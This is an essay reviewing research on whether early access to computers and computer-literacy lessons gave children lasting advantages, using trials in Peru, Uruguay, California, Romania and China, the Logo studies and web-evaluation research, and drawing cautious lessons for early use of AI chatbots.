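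England's experience with computing lessons shows how hard it is to teach the foundations to everyone. In the Royal Society's *Computing education is for everyone* (2025), Peyton Jones wrote that schools were serving future software developers, at most a fifth of pupils, reasonably well, but were doing a rather poor job for everyone else, including future accountants, doctors and lawyers who will use computers heavily. The share of pupils taking a digital qualification at about 14 to 16 fell from 71% in 2013 to 28% in 2023, and many children leave school without basic digital literacy. He blames an academic exam, a crowded timetable and a shortage of teachers. He still supports the aims of the 2014 curriculum, but now also wants a more practical exam for pupils who will use computers without building them.

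Researchers could measure how much knowledge and practice each contribute. They could recruit plumbers and office workers who had never used a chatbot, randomly assign half of each group to use one for six months, and then give everyone a chatbot and the same plumbing problems. If Reich's second story is right, the plumbers will do far better than the office workers and the six months will make little difference. If practice matters most, the experienced users in both groups will do better than the newcomers. Practice could also help the plumbers a lot and the office workers hardly at all, because only the plumbers can learn from the chatbot's mistakes.

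### The questions that divide the three views

Those who urge an early start expect the gap between early and late starters to last or grow. Eden's argument implies that it closes soon after the late starters begin. If general knowledge matters most, access alone should change little unless it also changes how much people learn about other subjects, in which case the effect could be good or bad. Randomised trials that gave some people computers and others none can test these predictions directly.

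The three views also differ on whether skills transfer. The case for starting early holds only if the habits people form with one model, such as checking its answers, still work with the next. Friedrichsen expects most of these habits to stop being useful when the product is replaced. Peyton Jones expects an understanding of how computers work to carry over to new technologies, though he is cautious about broader transfer.

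A skill can transfer perfectly to a new tool and still lose its value once everyone has it, so how fast skills lose value is a separate question from whether they transfer. Friedrichsen's estimate of about a year applies to tricks for particular AI tools. Starting two years early could be well worth it if the skills that employers pay for last ten years, but if they last one year, the early starter will have to learn again alongside everyone else.

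Finally, the evidence from computers applies to AI only if the two are enough alike. On the podcast Make It Mindful, Reich said of AI, "It is different. They're all different", and added that people easily forget how magical earlier technologies seemed. Anyone who dislikes what the computer evidence shows can say that AI is different, so it matters which differences would change the result. People can talk to a chatbot in ordinary language, so early users have less to learn than they did with the first computers. Unlike a word processor, a chatbot can also do a pupil's homework, so early use may leave pupils knowing less. But it can also explain the homework to a pupil who asks, and a pupil who uses it that way for years might build up the general knowledge that Peyton Jones and Reich expect to last.

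## What happened to people who were given computers

If early practice with computers gives a lasting advantage, it should show up in cases where luck decided who got computers first. Researchers have found or created several such cases, and in one they tracked pupils for about ten years.

### Laptops in rural Peru

One Laptop per Child began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a team designed a cheap, sturdy laptop called the XO for children in poor countries. They announced it in 2005 as the $100 laptop, but governments paid about $200. About 40 countries joined, and Peru took the most laptops, 902,000. Each XO came with about 200 books and 39 programs for writing, drawing, music, games and simple programming. It could not run Windows software, and few of the rural schools that got it had internet access.

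Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, followed 531 rural primary schools in Peru. A lottery had assigned 296 of them to a laptop programme and left out the other 235. Before the programme started, the schools had about two computers for every hundred pupils, and fewer than half had piped water. By the end of 2009 the chosen schools had a laptop for every pupil and the others had almost none. The government later sent some laptops to the other schools, which had about four for every ten pupils by 2019.

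Giving laptops to schools in Peru did not clearly improve test scores. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a summary of the study, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) report that second-graders' national exam results rule out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations, and Kraft calls effects below that size small. Second-graders had used the laptops for two years at most, so the researchers also followed pupils into secondary school. In eighth grade, at about thirteen, children from the laptop schools were 0.03 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.01 behind in reading. Both differences could easily be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a mathematics gain of 0.10. The laptops had no significant effect on finishing primary or secondary school or on entering university.

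It is less clear whether the laptops did harm, and the researchers have softened their account. The working paper *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reported that children from laptop schools were 2.2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time than other children, about 70% of whom did so, and 3.1 points less likely to finish secondary school on time. The Inter-American Development Bank's catalogue entry for the paper describes these effects as "negative and significant". But the researchers had tested seven measures of progress through school. Testing seven unrelated measures, none of which has really changed, gives about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. After a correction for this, none of the seven was significant even at the 10% level.

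One sign of harm remains, but the evidence for it is weak. Each year, about 87% of pupils would have moved up to the next grade without the laptops, and the share was about one percentage point lower in the laptop schools. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the researchers' own article for a general audience, reports that this effect is barely significant at the 10% level after correction. Any children it held back seem to have caught up, because about 96% of pupils in both groups eventually finished primary school.

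### Skill on one machine

The pupils learned to use the laptops. In November 2013, four years into the programme, the researchers gave about 2,100 fifth- and sixth-graders in 140 of the schools three practical tests, one on the XO, one on an ordinary personal computer and one on the internet. On the XO test, pupils from the laptop schools scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than the other pupils. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, far more than most school programmes achieve on any test.

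On the ordinary computer the gain was 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move the same pupil to about the 57th percentile. It was only marginally significant, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.35. Perhaps two fifths of the skill carried over to a different machine, but the data are also consistent with no transfer or with transfer of most of the skill. On the internet test the gain was 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Very few of these children had internet access at school or at home, so the laptops had given them almost no practice with it.

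The comparison understates how much children learn from having an XO laptop, because by then about 29% of pupils in the other schools also had their own XO at school. This does not affect the contrast between the three tests, because the same children took all three.

An earlier trial in Peru showed the same pattern more clearly. Yanguas (2020) reports in *Technology and Educational Choices* that children who got the programme's laptops for use at home became better at using those laptops, which ran Linux, but no better at using Windows. When researchers then gave some children free internet access, their computer and internet skills improved, but their mathematics, reading and school grades did not.

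The laptops also did little to improve general abilities. Cueto and colleagues tested the pupils' abstract reasoning with incomplete patterns, how many words they could write that began with a given letter, and how fast they could match symbols to numbers. Pupils gained only on the word test, by 0.19 standard deviations, and this gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

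The children got a head start in using the XO laptop, but there was weak evidence that this skill transferred and almost none that their general skill improved. Nobody tested them again after they had moved on to other machines, so the study cannot show how long their lead on the XO lasted. After four years with a laptop, they were not ahead in mathematics or reading.

### Free computers at Butte College

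Peru's records stopped when the oldest pupils were only about eighteen, so they can't show whether the laptops affected pay. A smaller trial in California tracked earnings. In autumn 2006 Butte College, a public two-year college, wrote to its 1,042 new full-time students on financial aid and offered them the chance to win a free computer. The 286 who applied were 25 on average, and most had household incomes below $20,000 a year. Researchers chose 141 of them by lottery to receive a refurbished desktop with Windows 2000 and office programs.

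Fairlie and Bahr (2018) report in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings* that two years later, two thirds of the winners rated their computer skills as very good or excellent, compared with half of the losers. This gap is approximate because the students rated themselves and about a third did not answer the survey. By the two-year mark, 28% of the losers had also obtained a new computer. Fairlie and London (2012) found in *The Effects of Home Computers on Educational Outcomes* that the winners also did slightly better in their studies, by about 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure.

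Fairlie and Bahr matched all 286 students to California's payroll records for the next seven years, to the end of 2013. The winners earned an average of $2,640 a quarter and the losers $2,808, including the many quarters in which a student earned nothing. After adjusting for differences in background, the researchers estimated that a free computer changed quarterly earnings by −$254, with a confidence interval from −$937 to +$429. Winners were no more likely to have a job. They were also no more likely to be enrolled in college, which might otherwise have explained low earnings.

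That interval runs from a loss of a third of average earnings to a gain of 15%, so the trial rules out only very large gains. The sample is too small to detect a gain of about 2%, which is the increase in earnings Kraft associates with a 0.20 gain in achievement.

If practice compounds, the winners' lead in earnings should grow over time, so the change from year to year is more informative than the average. The winners earned $358 a quarter more than the losers in the first year, $818 less in the fourth and $192 less in the seventh. None of these differences is significant at the 5% level, and the seventh-year data are consistent with the winners earning anywhere from 37% less than the losers' average to 27% more. The results show no sign of a growing lead, but they don't rule out a modest one.

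Butte's students were adults, and most were already used to seeing computers around them, so the trial may have come too late in their lives to test whether starting in childhood helps. It does test whether having a computer and better computer skills at the start of a career quickly leads to higher pay.

### What a survey would have shown

Fairlie and Bahr then used the method researchers have to rely on without a trial, comparing people who had a computer at home with people who did not. They used a large American government survey from 2011 and adjusted for age, sex, race, education, marital status, home ownership and state. Those with a computer earned $1,208 more a quarter. Among people aged 18 to 34 with some college education or a two-year degree, the group most like Butte's students, the difference was $748.

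People may buy computers because they earn more, so the researchers dropped everyone who had bought one that year, and the estimates hardly changed. The gap grew when they paired each owner with a similar person who had no computer. Owners were also more likely to have a job, and young owners were 12 to 16 percentage points more likely to be in college.

The survey's estimate that home computer owners earn $748 more a quarter held up under several methods, but it is well above $429, the top of the trial's confidence interval. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the survey compares current owners with non-owners, while many people who didn't win a computer in the trial bought one later. Selection bias is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap, since the survey did not measure traits such as ambition. Studies comparing workers who used computers on the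 job with those who did not had the same problem.

### Vouchers in Romania and home computers for Californian children

Romania's government offered low-income children in public schools vouchers to buy computers. It had a fixed number of vouchers, so it ranked families by income and gave them to the poorest first until they ran out. The economists Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches compared children just above and just below the cut-off. Their families had almost the same income, so which of them got a voucher was close to random.

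Fairlie and London report that in this comparison, children whose families won vouchers had lower grades but better computer skills and higher scores for cognitive ability. Their grades may have been lower because they played games on the computers they also needed for homework. The higher cognitive scores are harder to explain, and they are the best evidence from these studies that a computer can build more general abilities than computer skills. Peru's trial, which used its own tests of reasoning and memory, found no reliable gain in such abilities. Neither the grades nor the cognitive scores show what the children earned as adults.

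Fairlie also ran a trial with the economist Jonathan Robinson that gave home computers to schoolchildren in California. Bianchi, Lu and Song (2020), in *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development*, cite it as evidence that computers improve pupils' computer skills. They also list it with three other studies of home computers, most of which found that the computers had no effect on students' performance or lowered it. Of the four, only the Butte College study found small gains, and its participants were adults who had chosen to go to college. Yanguas suggests that college students may be more likely than children to use a computer for study, either by nature or because of their surroundings.

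### A whole country with laptops

Uruguay was the first country to give a laptop to every pupil in its public primary and middle schools. The program, Plan Ceibal, began in 2007 and also connected the schools to the internet. It reached all public primary schools by 2009 and all public middle schools by 2011. The share of young people in the affected age groups with a computer at home rose from about 70% to 90%.

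Everyone in the public system got a laptop, so there was no lottery. Yanguas compared people just young enough to receive one with people who had just left middle school, province by province, at about age nineteen. Her method assumes that schooling would otherwise have continued along its earlier trend, so her evidence is weaker than a lottery would give. But her study covers a much larger population than Butte's 286 students, and it follows children into early adulthood.

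Pupils with laptops had completed about a month less schooling than the trend predicted, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a gain of more than about three months. The share who finished high school or went to university did not rise. Pupils from public schools did not close the gap with those from private schools, though they now had as many computers.

Early exposure could give an advantage that outlasts the first tool if it steers people into computing. Yanguas tested this using more than 50,000 entrants to Uruguay's main public university, which enrols over 80% of the country's university students. Those who had been young enough to get a Plan Ceibal laptop were no more likely to choose a technology degree. About 4% took computer-related degrees, and the estimated effect was a fall of half a percentage point (interval −1.8 to +2.3). Those eligible for laptops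 were somewhat less likely to choose science and technology as a broad field and more likely to choose social sciences, but these shifts were significant only when she left out the age groups that were only partly covered by the program.

The interval is wide enough to include an important effect. If 4% of students choose computing, an extra two percentage points would be a 50% increase, and a country might well think that worth the price of the laptops. But the estimates don't support the expectation that giving every child a laptop produces large numbers of programmers.

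Yanguas thinks one reason for this result is that the groups without laptops caught up. By eighteen, young people who had been too old for the programme were as likely to have a computer at home as those who had received one, so the head start in access had gone before most of them reached university. The laptop group had still started earlier, and at school, but did not complete more years of education. Yanguas puts the cost at about $600 a pupil, and calculates that the same money could have paid for full-time teachers in 100 schools, an approach that had shown promising results for poorer children.

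### Recorded lessons in China

One programme appears to have benefited pupils years later, and it differed from the others in using technology to deliver lessons. From 2004 to 2007 China's government sent equipment to rural primary and middle schools, reaching more than 100 million pupils. Small village schools got televisions and DVD players, larger primary schools also got satellite dishes, and middle schools got all of these plus a computer room. The Ministry of Education picked experienced teachers, mostly from selective city schools, and recorded them teaching the standard curriculum at a pace suited to rural children. At the time, only about 14% of teachers in rural secondary schools had a university degree.

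The equipment reached counties in different years. Bianchi and colleagues compared people who were fourteen or younger when it reached their county, and so had it in middle school, with people who were already too old. They used survey records for about 5,000 people from rural areas, collected seven to ten years after the programme began. The younger group had completed about 0.85 more years of schooling and scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Chinese. They were also 8 percentage points more likely to use the internet, and those with jobs earned 59% more. The journal version, *The Effects of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2022), also found that the younger group had worse mental health.

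The 59% gain in earnings is suspiciously large for a programme that cost at most $17 a pupil. The researchers estimate that extra schooling accounts for about a third of it. Counties were not chosen at random, so something else might have changed in them at about the same time. The results held when the researchers checked for other school reforms and the opening of trade. Still, the earnings gain should be treated with more caution than the gains in schooling and test scores, which are in line with what better teaching can do.

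The pupils in these schools got experience with computers as well as good lectures, and either could have helped them. Bianchi and colleagues think the lectures mattered most, and give several reasons. Schools commonly dropped computer lessons in the last year of middle school to prepare for the high-school entrance exam, yet pupils who got the equipment only in that year gained almost as much as those who had it throughout. The gains were also no larger in counties with more internet access, where pupils could have practised outside school. Girls and children of less-educated fathers gained more in schooling, which fits the idea that good teaching most helps those who get least of it at home.

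This evidence supports teaching as the explanation, but does not rule out familiarity with computers. The programme had much the same effect on pupils who had three years of lectures as on those who had one, although more lectures should have helped more if the lectures were what mattered. The researchers suggest that the lectures taught pupils a better way to study, such as working out unfamiliar words instead of memorising a poem, and that one year was enough to learn it. This is plausible, but they did not observe it. They also found that two thirds of the extra earnings came from higher pay within the same kind of job, and suggest that pupils used to computers may have been readier for workplaces that were introducing them.

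If the teaching produced the results, the Chinese programme is evidence for the value of general knowledge but provides little evidence about early exposure, because a good recorded mathematics lesson would have helped on any screen. The study compares people who had the lessons with people who never did, not early starters with late ones, so it cannot show that a pupil who waited three years for the same lessons would have lost anything.

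### Would trained teachers have made the difference?

People often blame the disappointing results on governments handing out computers without teaching teachers to use them, and Cueto and colleagues partly agree. Teachers in other Peruvian schools used computers in class for about 3.7 hours a week. Teachers in the laptop schools used them for only about 0.8 hours more, a difference that could be due to chance. Children used the laptops more for entertainment, but not reliably more for schoolwork.

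Peru did train teachers, though. The programme planned a 40-hour course, and about 63% of teachers in the laptop schools reported some training, against 28% in the others. Those who got it had about four days. In the researchers' tests, they were not significantly better at using the XO, ordinary computers or the internet. So the objection can only be that the training was poor or too short. That may be true, but the trial tested only one kind of training, so it doesn't show what good training would have done.

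The objection doesn't apply to Butte College, where no teacher had to change anything. Students took a computer home, said they had become better at using it, and did not earn more. The Romanian vouchers also put computers in homes. In both cases, people practiced as much as they chose, which is the kind of exposure many parents have in mind when they worry that a child will fall behind.

The Chinese gains also did not seem to depend on local teachers becoming skilled. The government trained more than 800,000 of them, but according to accounts from schools, they mostly played the recordings and did not work them into their own lessons. Bianchi and colleagues cite a trial in India in which learning software improved pupils' results without changing the quality of their teachers.

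Schools may benefit more from technology over time, although training did not help. The economists Leah Lakdawala, Eduardo Nakasone and Kevin Kho found that after Peruvian primary schools got internet access, second-graders' scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations in the first year and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. Perhaps teachers needed that long to learn to use it. The schools that got the internet were not chosen at random, so this is weaker evidence than the laptop trial, in which scores showed no upward trend over the eight years after the laptops arrived.

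If the objection is right and laptops help only when a good teacher directs their use, then the advantage comes from the teaching. A pupil who starts at fourteen with a good teacher may do better than one who has had a laptop since seven without guidance, and "start early" would be the wrong advice even where the technology works.

### What remains untested

None of these studies compares early starters with similar late starters and follows both into work. The Peru study comes closest, because many control schools eventually got some laptops, but they never had as many as the treatment schools. At Butte College, students who didn't win a computer later bought their own, but nobody recorded when, so researchers can't tell when, or whether, they caught up.

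Among the studies of children who were given computers, only the Chinese one measured pay in adulthood, and its computers came with better lessons. The Peruvian children who were in second grade in 2009 are now in their mid-twenties. If researchers can match them to payroll or tax records, they could use the same 531 schools to test whether the laptops affected earnings. Few of these children went to university, so the study would mostly cover people in ordinary jobs.

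A few people could also have gained a great deal without noticeably changing the averages. Suppose that one in 500 children who take a computer home learns to program and ends up with a career in software. That would be about two children in the laptop schools in Peru's skill survey, and probably nobody at Butte College. To detect such rare gains, researchers would need a large lottery and records of occupations decades later. Parents may be right that having a computer at twelve helped a famous programmer, but that example doesn't show how many other twelve-year-olds had one too.

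Most of the participants were poor, and many went to weak schools. Better-off children, whose parents could help them and pay for books, clubs and software, might have used the same machines differently. In Peru, on-time completion of primary school fell more among children whose parents or guardians had little education, and the extra use of laptops for entertainment was concentrated in poorer families. This suggests that richer children would have lost less, though it does not show that they would have gained.

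The computers in these trials could not do a pupil's homework or explain it on request, so a chatbot could help or harm learning more than a laptop does.

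## What became of the computer skills schools taught

Most of the trials in Peru, California and Romania tested what people gained from having a computer. Since the late 1970s, schools have also taught computer literacy, the computing skills everyone was expected to need. The lessons have changed about once a decade, from programming to typing and office software, then to searching the web, and then back to programming. Each change made it clearer which earlier lessons were still useful.

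### Programming as literacy

The first lessons were mostly in BASIC, a programming language that two Dartmouth College mathematicians designed in 1964 for non-specialist students. Many home computers of the early 1980s started up in BASIC, and users typed a command even to load a game, so programming looked like the normal way to use a computer. Katharine Davis Fishman reported in the 1980s, in *Fad or fountainhead?*, that more than half of American schools had bought at least one microcomputer. She added that schools that had bought the machines for drills were increasingly teaching children to program.

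The two reasons schools most often gave for teaching programming were that it was a large part of using a computer and that it would improve children's thinking in general. The first reason weakened once people could use software with menus and a mouse. By the mid-1990s an office worker could use a computer all day without writing code, and the commands a pupil had memorised in 1983 were of little use. The ideas behind those commands lasted longer, since a loop or a variable works in much the same way in Python today.

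The claim that programming improved thinking could be tested by experiment, and it was made most strongly for Logo. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped to develop this language for children, who used it to steer a "turtle" around the screen. A child could draw a square by telling the turtle four times to go forward 50 steps and turn right 90 degrees. Papert expected children to pick up powerful ideas, such as breaking a problem into parts, by exploring on their own without a set curriculum. By late 1983, between 200,000 and 250,000 children were using Logo, according to the company that sold it, as reported in The Daily Papert's *Debate Grows on LOGO's Effect on Thinking Skills*.

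### What thirty hours of Logo did

Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, psychologists at Bank Street College of Education, tested Papert's expectation at a private school in Manhattan. They describe two experiments in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984). They measured planning because a program won't work until the programmer has decided what it will do and in what order.

In the first experiment, one class of 8- and 9-year-olds and one of 11- and 12-year-olds learned Logo during the 1981–82 school year. Each class of 25 had six computers, at a time when American elementary schools that had any computers averaged one for every 183 pupils. The teachers were well trained in Logo but mostly let the children choose their own projects, as Papert advised. The children programmed for about 30 hours on average.

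Pea and Kurland then tested 16 of these children and 16 from classes that had not learned Logo. Each child looked at a map of an imaginary classroom and tried to plan the shortest route for one person to do six chores, including watering the plants, washing the blackboards, feeding a hamster and pushing in 17 chairs. The chores broke down into at least 39 actions. Finishing each chore before starting the next meant walking much further than necessary, so a good planner had to split up the chores and group the actions by place. This is close to what a programmer does when dividing a task into parts.

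The children could revise their plans as often as they liked, and they took the test again four months later. The shortest route scored 100, and a route 20% longer scored 80. The Logo children's final plans averaged 83 on the first test and 97 on the second, while the other children's averaged 64 and 84. The Logo group was ahead both times, but it had already used Logo for about two months before the first test, and Pea and Kurland had picked children who spent a lot of time on it. The other children improved slightly more between the tests. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the routes, in how the children improved them, or in the kinds of decisions they described while thinking aloud. With only eight children of each age in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect, and the older Logo children were already close to a perfect score.

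A year later, the researchers made the test much more like programming. Each child gave typed commands to an imaginary one-armed robot, such as to walk to the shelf and pick up the sponge, and the computer rejected any command the robot couldn't carry out. After each plan, the child learned how long the robot would take, and half the children also watched it follow the plan on screen. The teachers also gave more direct lessons in Logo than before. Half of the 64 children tested had learned Logo.

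The researchers expected the programmers to write faster plans, use the feedback more, think longer before starting, and correct a plan rather than begin again, but the programmers did none of these things. The fastest possible plan took 900 seconds. By the third attempt, the programmers' plans averaged about 1,160 seconds and the other children's about 1,135. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a confidence interval for the difference from about 100 seconds slower to 45 seconds faster for the programmers. A 45-second gain would be 0.3 standard deviations, which Kraft would call large, so the experiment does not prove that Logo had no effect on planning, but it is strong evidence against a dramatic effect.

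Pea and Kurland thought the most likely reason was how the children were taught. Teachers had been told not to teach but not what to do instead, and children didn't discover general lessons about planning on their own. The children may also have needed more time, but more time did not help the high-school pupils in a later paper by Kurland, Pea and colleagues, *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* (1986). After two years of lessons, many of those pupils still had only a rudimentary understanding of programming, and the researchers found no transfer to other kinds of reasoning.

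Pea and Kurland also pointed out that nobody had tried teaching thinking skills explicitly through programming. The psychologists David Klahr and Sharon Carver did so in *Cognitive Objectives in a LOGO Debugging Curriculum* (1988). They taught children to find the fault in a Logo program by comparing the result with what they wanted, working out which part of the program could cause the difference, and looking there first. The children then got better at finding mistakes in written directions that had nothing to do with computers. This was a much narrower result than Papert had hoped for, because the children transferred one explicitly taught procedure to tasks where the same procedure worked.

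### The BBC Micro

Britain went further than most countries and tried to teach its whole population about computers. The BBC's Computer Literacy Project combined television with books, software, a helpline and a purpose-built computer, the BBC Micro, made by the Cambridge company Acorn. The BBC says the project included more than 100 television programmes and that 85% of schools and colleges took part. The Science Museum's *From the BBC Micro to the Raspberry Pi* reports that 80% of British schools had the machine by 1985.

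According to the museum's article, the children who learned on it grew up to fill a thriving computer industry. This is the most popular story about early exposure in Britain, and the main attempt to examine it is a 2012 report by the innovation charity Nesta and the Science Museum. In it, the museum curator Tilly Blyth asked whether more people became programmers because of the project or would have done so anyway, since cheap home computers were common in the 1980s.

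We can't answer that from her evidence. *The Legacy of the BBC Micro* draws on interviews and an online questionnaire, which she sent to about 150 people and publicised on Twitter. She aimed it at people who had been interested in computing in the 1980s, particularly those who might have founded or run companies. Of the 372 who started it, 292 finished. They can explain how they got into computing and what part the BBC Micro played, and their accounts are good evidence that a school computer was important to some careers. But even if all 292 had credited the machine, that wouldn't show how many of their classmates had used it and gone into something else, or how many programmers had learned on a rival computer.

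Schools presumably got computers in different years, so researchers could check whether pupils who left just after the computers arrived were more likely to work in computing than those who left just before. The programmes in Peru and Uruguay come closest to such a test, and neither showed a clear gain.

One legacy of the project is easier to trace. Archives of IT's *The BBC Computer Literacy Project* describes how Acorn's Stephen Furber and Sophie Wilson went on to develop the ARM processor, whose business later became a separate and very successful company. But Furber and Wilson were already engineers. If the BBC contract helped Acorn get that far, it gave an advantage to a firm and its industry, which is different from the advantage a parent hopes to give a child.

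### Typing and office software

By the 1990s schools were moving towards teaching word processors, spreadsheets and presentations, because employers used these programs. In England these skills came to make up most of the subject called information and communication technology (ICT). In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google, complained that British schools taught pupils how to use software but not how it was made. In January 2012 the education secretary, Michael Gove, said that children were bored by lessons in Word and Excel, and announced that he would scrap the ICT curriculum.

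Some of the computer skills schools taught have lasted well. The standard English keyboard layout dates from the 1870s and is still in use, so someone who learned to touch-type in 1985 can still do it. A spreadsheet formula that adds up a column works much as it did around 1980. Knowledge of where to find commands did not last as well. In 2007 Microsoft replaced the menus in Word and Excel with a new toolbar, and people who had learned the position of each command had to look for them again. Skill with a tool can last for decades if later products keep the same design.

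These skills are still used, but they are so common that people who learn them early soon have little advantage. In an international test in 2023, 87% of pupils aged about fourteen could download a file from a chat message, and 94% could open at least one of two links in a document.

### Judging a web page

When the web reached classrooms, schools had to teach pupils to judge what they read there, because anyone could publish, and many turned to checklists. Students use a well-known one from librarians at California State University, Chico, to check whether a page is current, relevant, authoritative and accurate, and to consider its purpose. Pupils learned to look for a qualified author, references at the end, and an address ending in .org or .edu. Teachers expected these habits to protect pupils on any website they would ever visit.

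For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University gave live web pages to ten professional fact checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates to see what experts do instead. All 45 participants spent at least four hours a day online.

One task was to compare two medical websites on bullying. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians couldn't decide, and 60% of the students chose the College. Students and historians trusted the College's official-looking logo, .org address, scientific abstract and list of references. A checklist tells people to look for these features, but by then anyone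 who wanted to mislead readers could supply them all.

The fact checkers left the page after about half a minute on average, opened new browser tabs and looked up the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. On a site about the minimum wage, the checkers took 51 seconds on average to find that the Employment Policies Institute was behind it, while historians took 3 minutes 40 seconds and students 5 minutes 18 seconds. All ten checkers then traced it to a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, as did six historians and 40% of the students.

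The students were fastest on only one of the three tasks, finding out who had paid for a court case. They took 1 minute 42 seconds on average to name him, 26 seconds less than the checkers, but often relied on a partisan site. They averaged 2.3 out of 4 points for well-sourced answers, while the checkers averaged 3.6. The study was small, and the checkers were doing something close to their daily job, so it can't show how much of their skill came from training. It does show that intelligence and thousands of hours online were not enough to make the students careful about sources.

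Technical knowledge also mattered. One historian tried to find out who ran the minimum wage site but searched for its name without quotation marks. Her searches returned nothing useful, and she went back to studying the page itself.

The problem was common in larger surveys. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested 3,446 American high-school pupils, a sample chosen to match the national population. About half thought that an anonymous video was strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States, although the footage was from Russia. When pupils evaluated a climate website with ties to the fossil fuel industry, 96% didn't consider why those ties might matter.

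Pupils can learn the experts' method fairly quickly. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers in one city's schools to give six one-hour lessons over three months. Their pupils became significantly better at judging web pages than similar pupils who took the ordinary course. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online course, found that college students can also learn the method without a classroom. Both studies tested people soon after the lessons, so it is unclear how many still use the method years later. Still, six hours is very little compared with the years that the Stanford undergraduates had spent online.

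The checklist failed because it taught pupils to look for surface signs of a trustworthy page, and those signs stopped being informative once they became easy to produce. Asking who is behind a claim is still useful, but the way to find out may change as people get answers from chatbots, where there is no website to leave and look up elsewhere.

### Coding again

In 2012 the BBC relaunched its Computer Literacy Project, and in 2016 it gave a pocket-sized programmable computer, the micro:bit, to eleven- and twelve-year-olds across Britain. England had by then replaced ICT with a computing curriculum in which children write programs from the age of five. In the United States the charity Code.org began its Hour of Code, an introduction to programming, in 2013. Many younger children now use Scratch, in which they snap together coloured blocks instead of typing commands. Its designers at the Massachusetts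 Institute of Technology took much of their inspiration from Logo.

Governments cited jobs as a reason to teach coding, as forecasters of a programmer shortage had in the 1980s, and advocates again said that coding taught children to think. The evidence that it does is better than it was in 1984. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) combined 105 studies and found an average gain of 0.49 standard deviations on tests of abilities other than programming, such as creative thinking and mathematics. Gains in school achievement and literacy were among the smallest.

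The average of 0.49 is nearly five times the median Kraft found in school trials, which is a reason to be wary of it. The effects were smaller when the comparison group did another activity instead of nothing, and published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. There is probably some transfer, but the effect is smaller than 0.49. These studies don't measure what happened to the pupils as adults, and the first children to follow England's new curriculum from age five are still in their teens.

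### Are there digital natives?

In 2001 the American writer Marc Prensky called young people "digital natives", who had learned the language of computers and the internet as children learn their mother tongue. If growing up with technology were enough, schools would hardly need to teach computer skills. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) tested Prensky's idea in 2013, 2018 and 2023 by measuring the computer skills of pupils in about eighth grade.

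*Digital Natives* (2026), by Julian Fraillon, who works on the study, compares the three rounds. In the seven countries with results for both 2013 and 2023, the share of pupils who used computers or other digital devices at school every day rose by 39 percentage points on average. The share who reached level 2 on the test, which roughly means being able to gather and organise simple information on a computer, fell by 11 points, and the fall was significant in six of the seven countries.

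If use alone built computer skills, a rise in use that large should have raised the scores, but they fell. This doesn't show that using computers made pupils less skilled. The pandemic closed schools between the last two rounds, and reading scores fell in many rich countries over the same decade. The questions about daily use also changed slightly, and comparing countries can't show whether the pupils who started earliest did better.

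Nearly all pupils could open a link, but only 24% could describe a way to check whether a website was reliable, and 4% could describe two. Only 16% could find one sign that a site advertising a product might not be credible. Yet 84% said they could judge information on the internet at least moderately well. Of the 34 education systems that reported on their curriculum, 30 said it explicitly covered judging sources.

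Children also differ in digital skill long before secondary school. *The early roots of the digital divide*, by Passaretta and Gil-Hernández, uses a German national study that tested one group of children at about eight, and another at about twelve and again at about fifteen. Each extra year of parents' education went with a score about 0.10 standard deviations higher at eight and 0.13 higher at fifteen. The two figures come from different groups of children, but the gap was there early and changed little.

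Access to computers explained almost none of the gap in computer skills between children of more and less educated parents. At age eight, how long children had used a computer at home, how closely parents supervised them and what they used it for together accounted for about 4% of the gap, which could be due to chance. The number of computers at school made no difference at any age. When the researchers compared children with the same scores in mathematics, reading and science, the gap disappeared. Children of better-educated parents were better with computers mostly because they were better at school subjects, or because the same upbringing helped with both. The study did not compare early and late starters directly, so an early start might still have helped some children, even though it didn't explain the gap.

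### What carried over

Skills in reading and mathematics carried over to computers more reliably than computer practice carried over to anything else. *Reciprocal effects between information and communication technology literacy and conventional literacies* (2025), by the German psychologist Timo Gnambs, covers 13,335 ninth-graders from the same national study. It reports a correlation of 0.66 between digital skill and reading, and 0.64 between digital skill and mathematics, where 1 would mean that pupils ranked exactly the same on both. Part of the correlation comes from the test itself, because its questions are written and weak readers will struggle with them whatever the subject.

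Gnambs therefore also followed 4,872 pupils from sixth to twelfth grade. Among pupils with the same initial digital skill, similar reasoning ability and similar parents, those who were better at reading and mathematics improved more in digital skill over three years. Digital skill also predicted later gains in reading and mathematics. This is some support for an early start, but the finding concerns skill, not years of use, and the study can't rule out an unmeasured trait that helps with all these skills.

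Computer practice mostly carried over to similar tasks. Typing skill transferred to new keyboards, pupils could apply Klahr and Carver's fault-finding procedure to other sets of instructions, and some of the Peruvian pupils' laptop skill may have transferred to ordinary computers. Thirty hours of Logo did not make children noticeably better at planning, and years of using the web did not teach most pupils to ask who had written a page. When a broader skill did spread, a teacher had usually named it, shown pupils when to use it and made them practise it. Schools can do this with fourteen-year-olds as well as with seven-year-olds.

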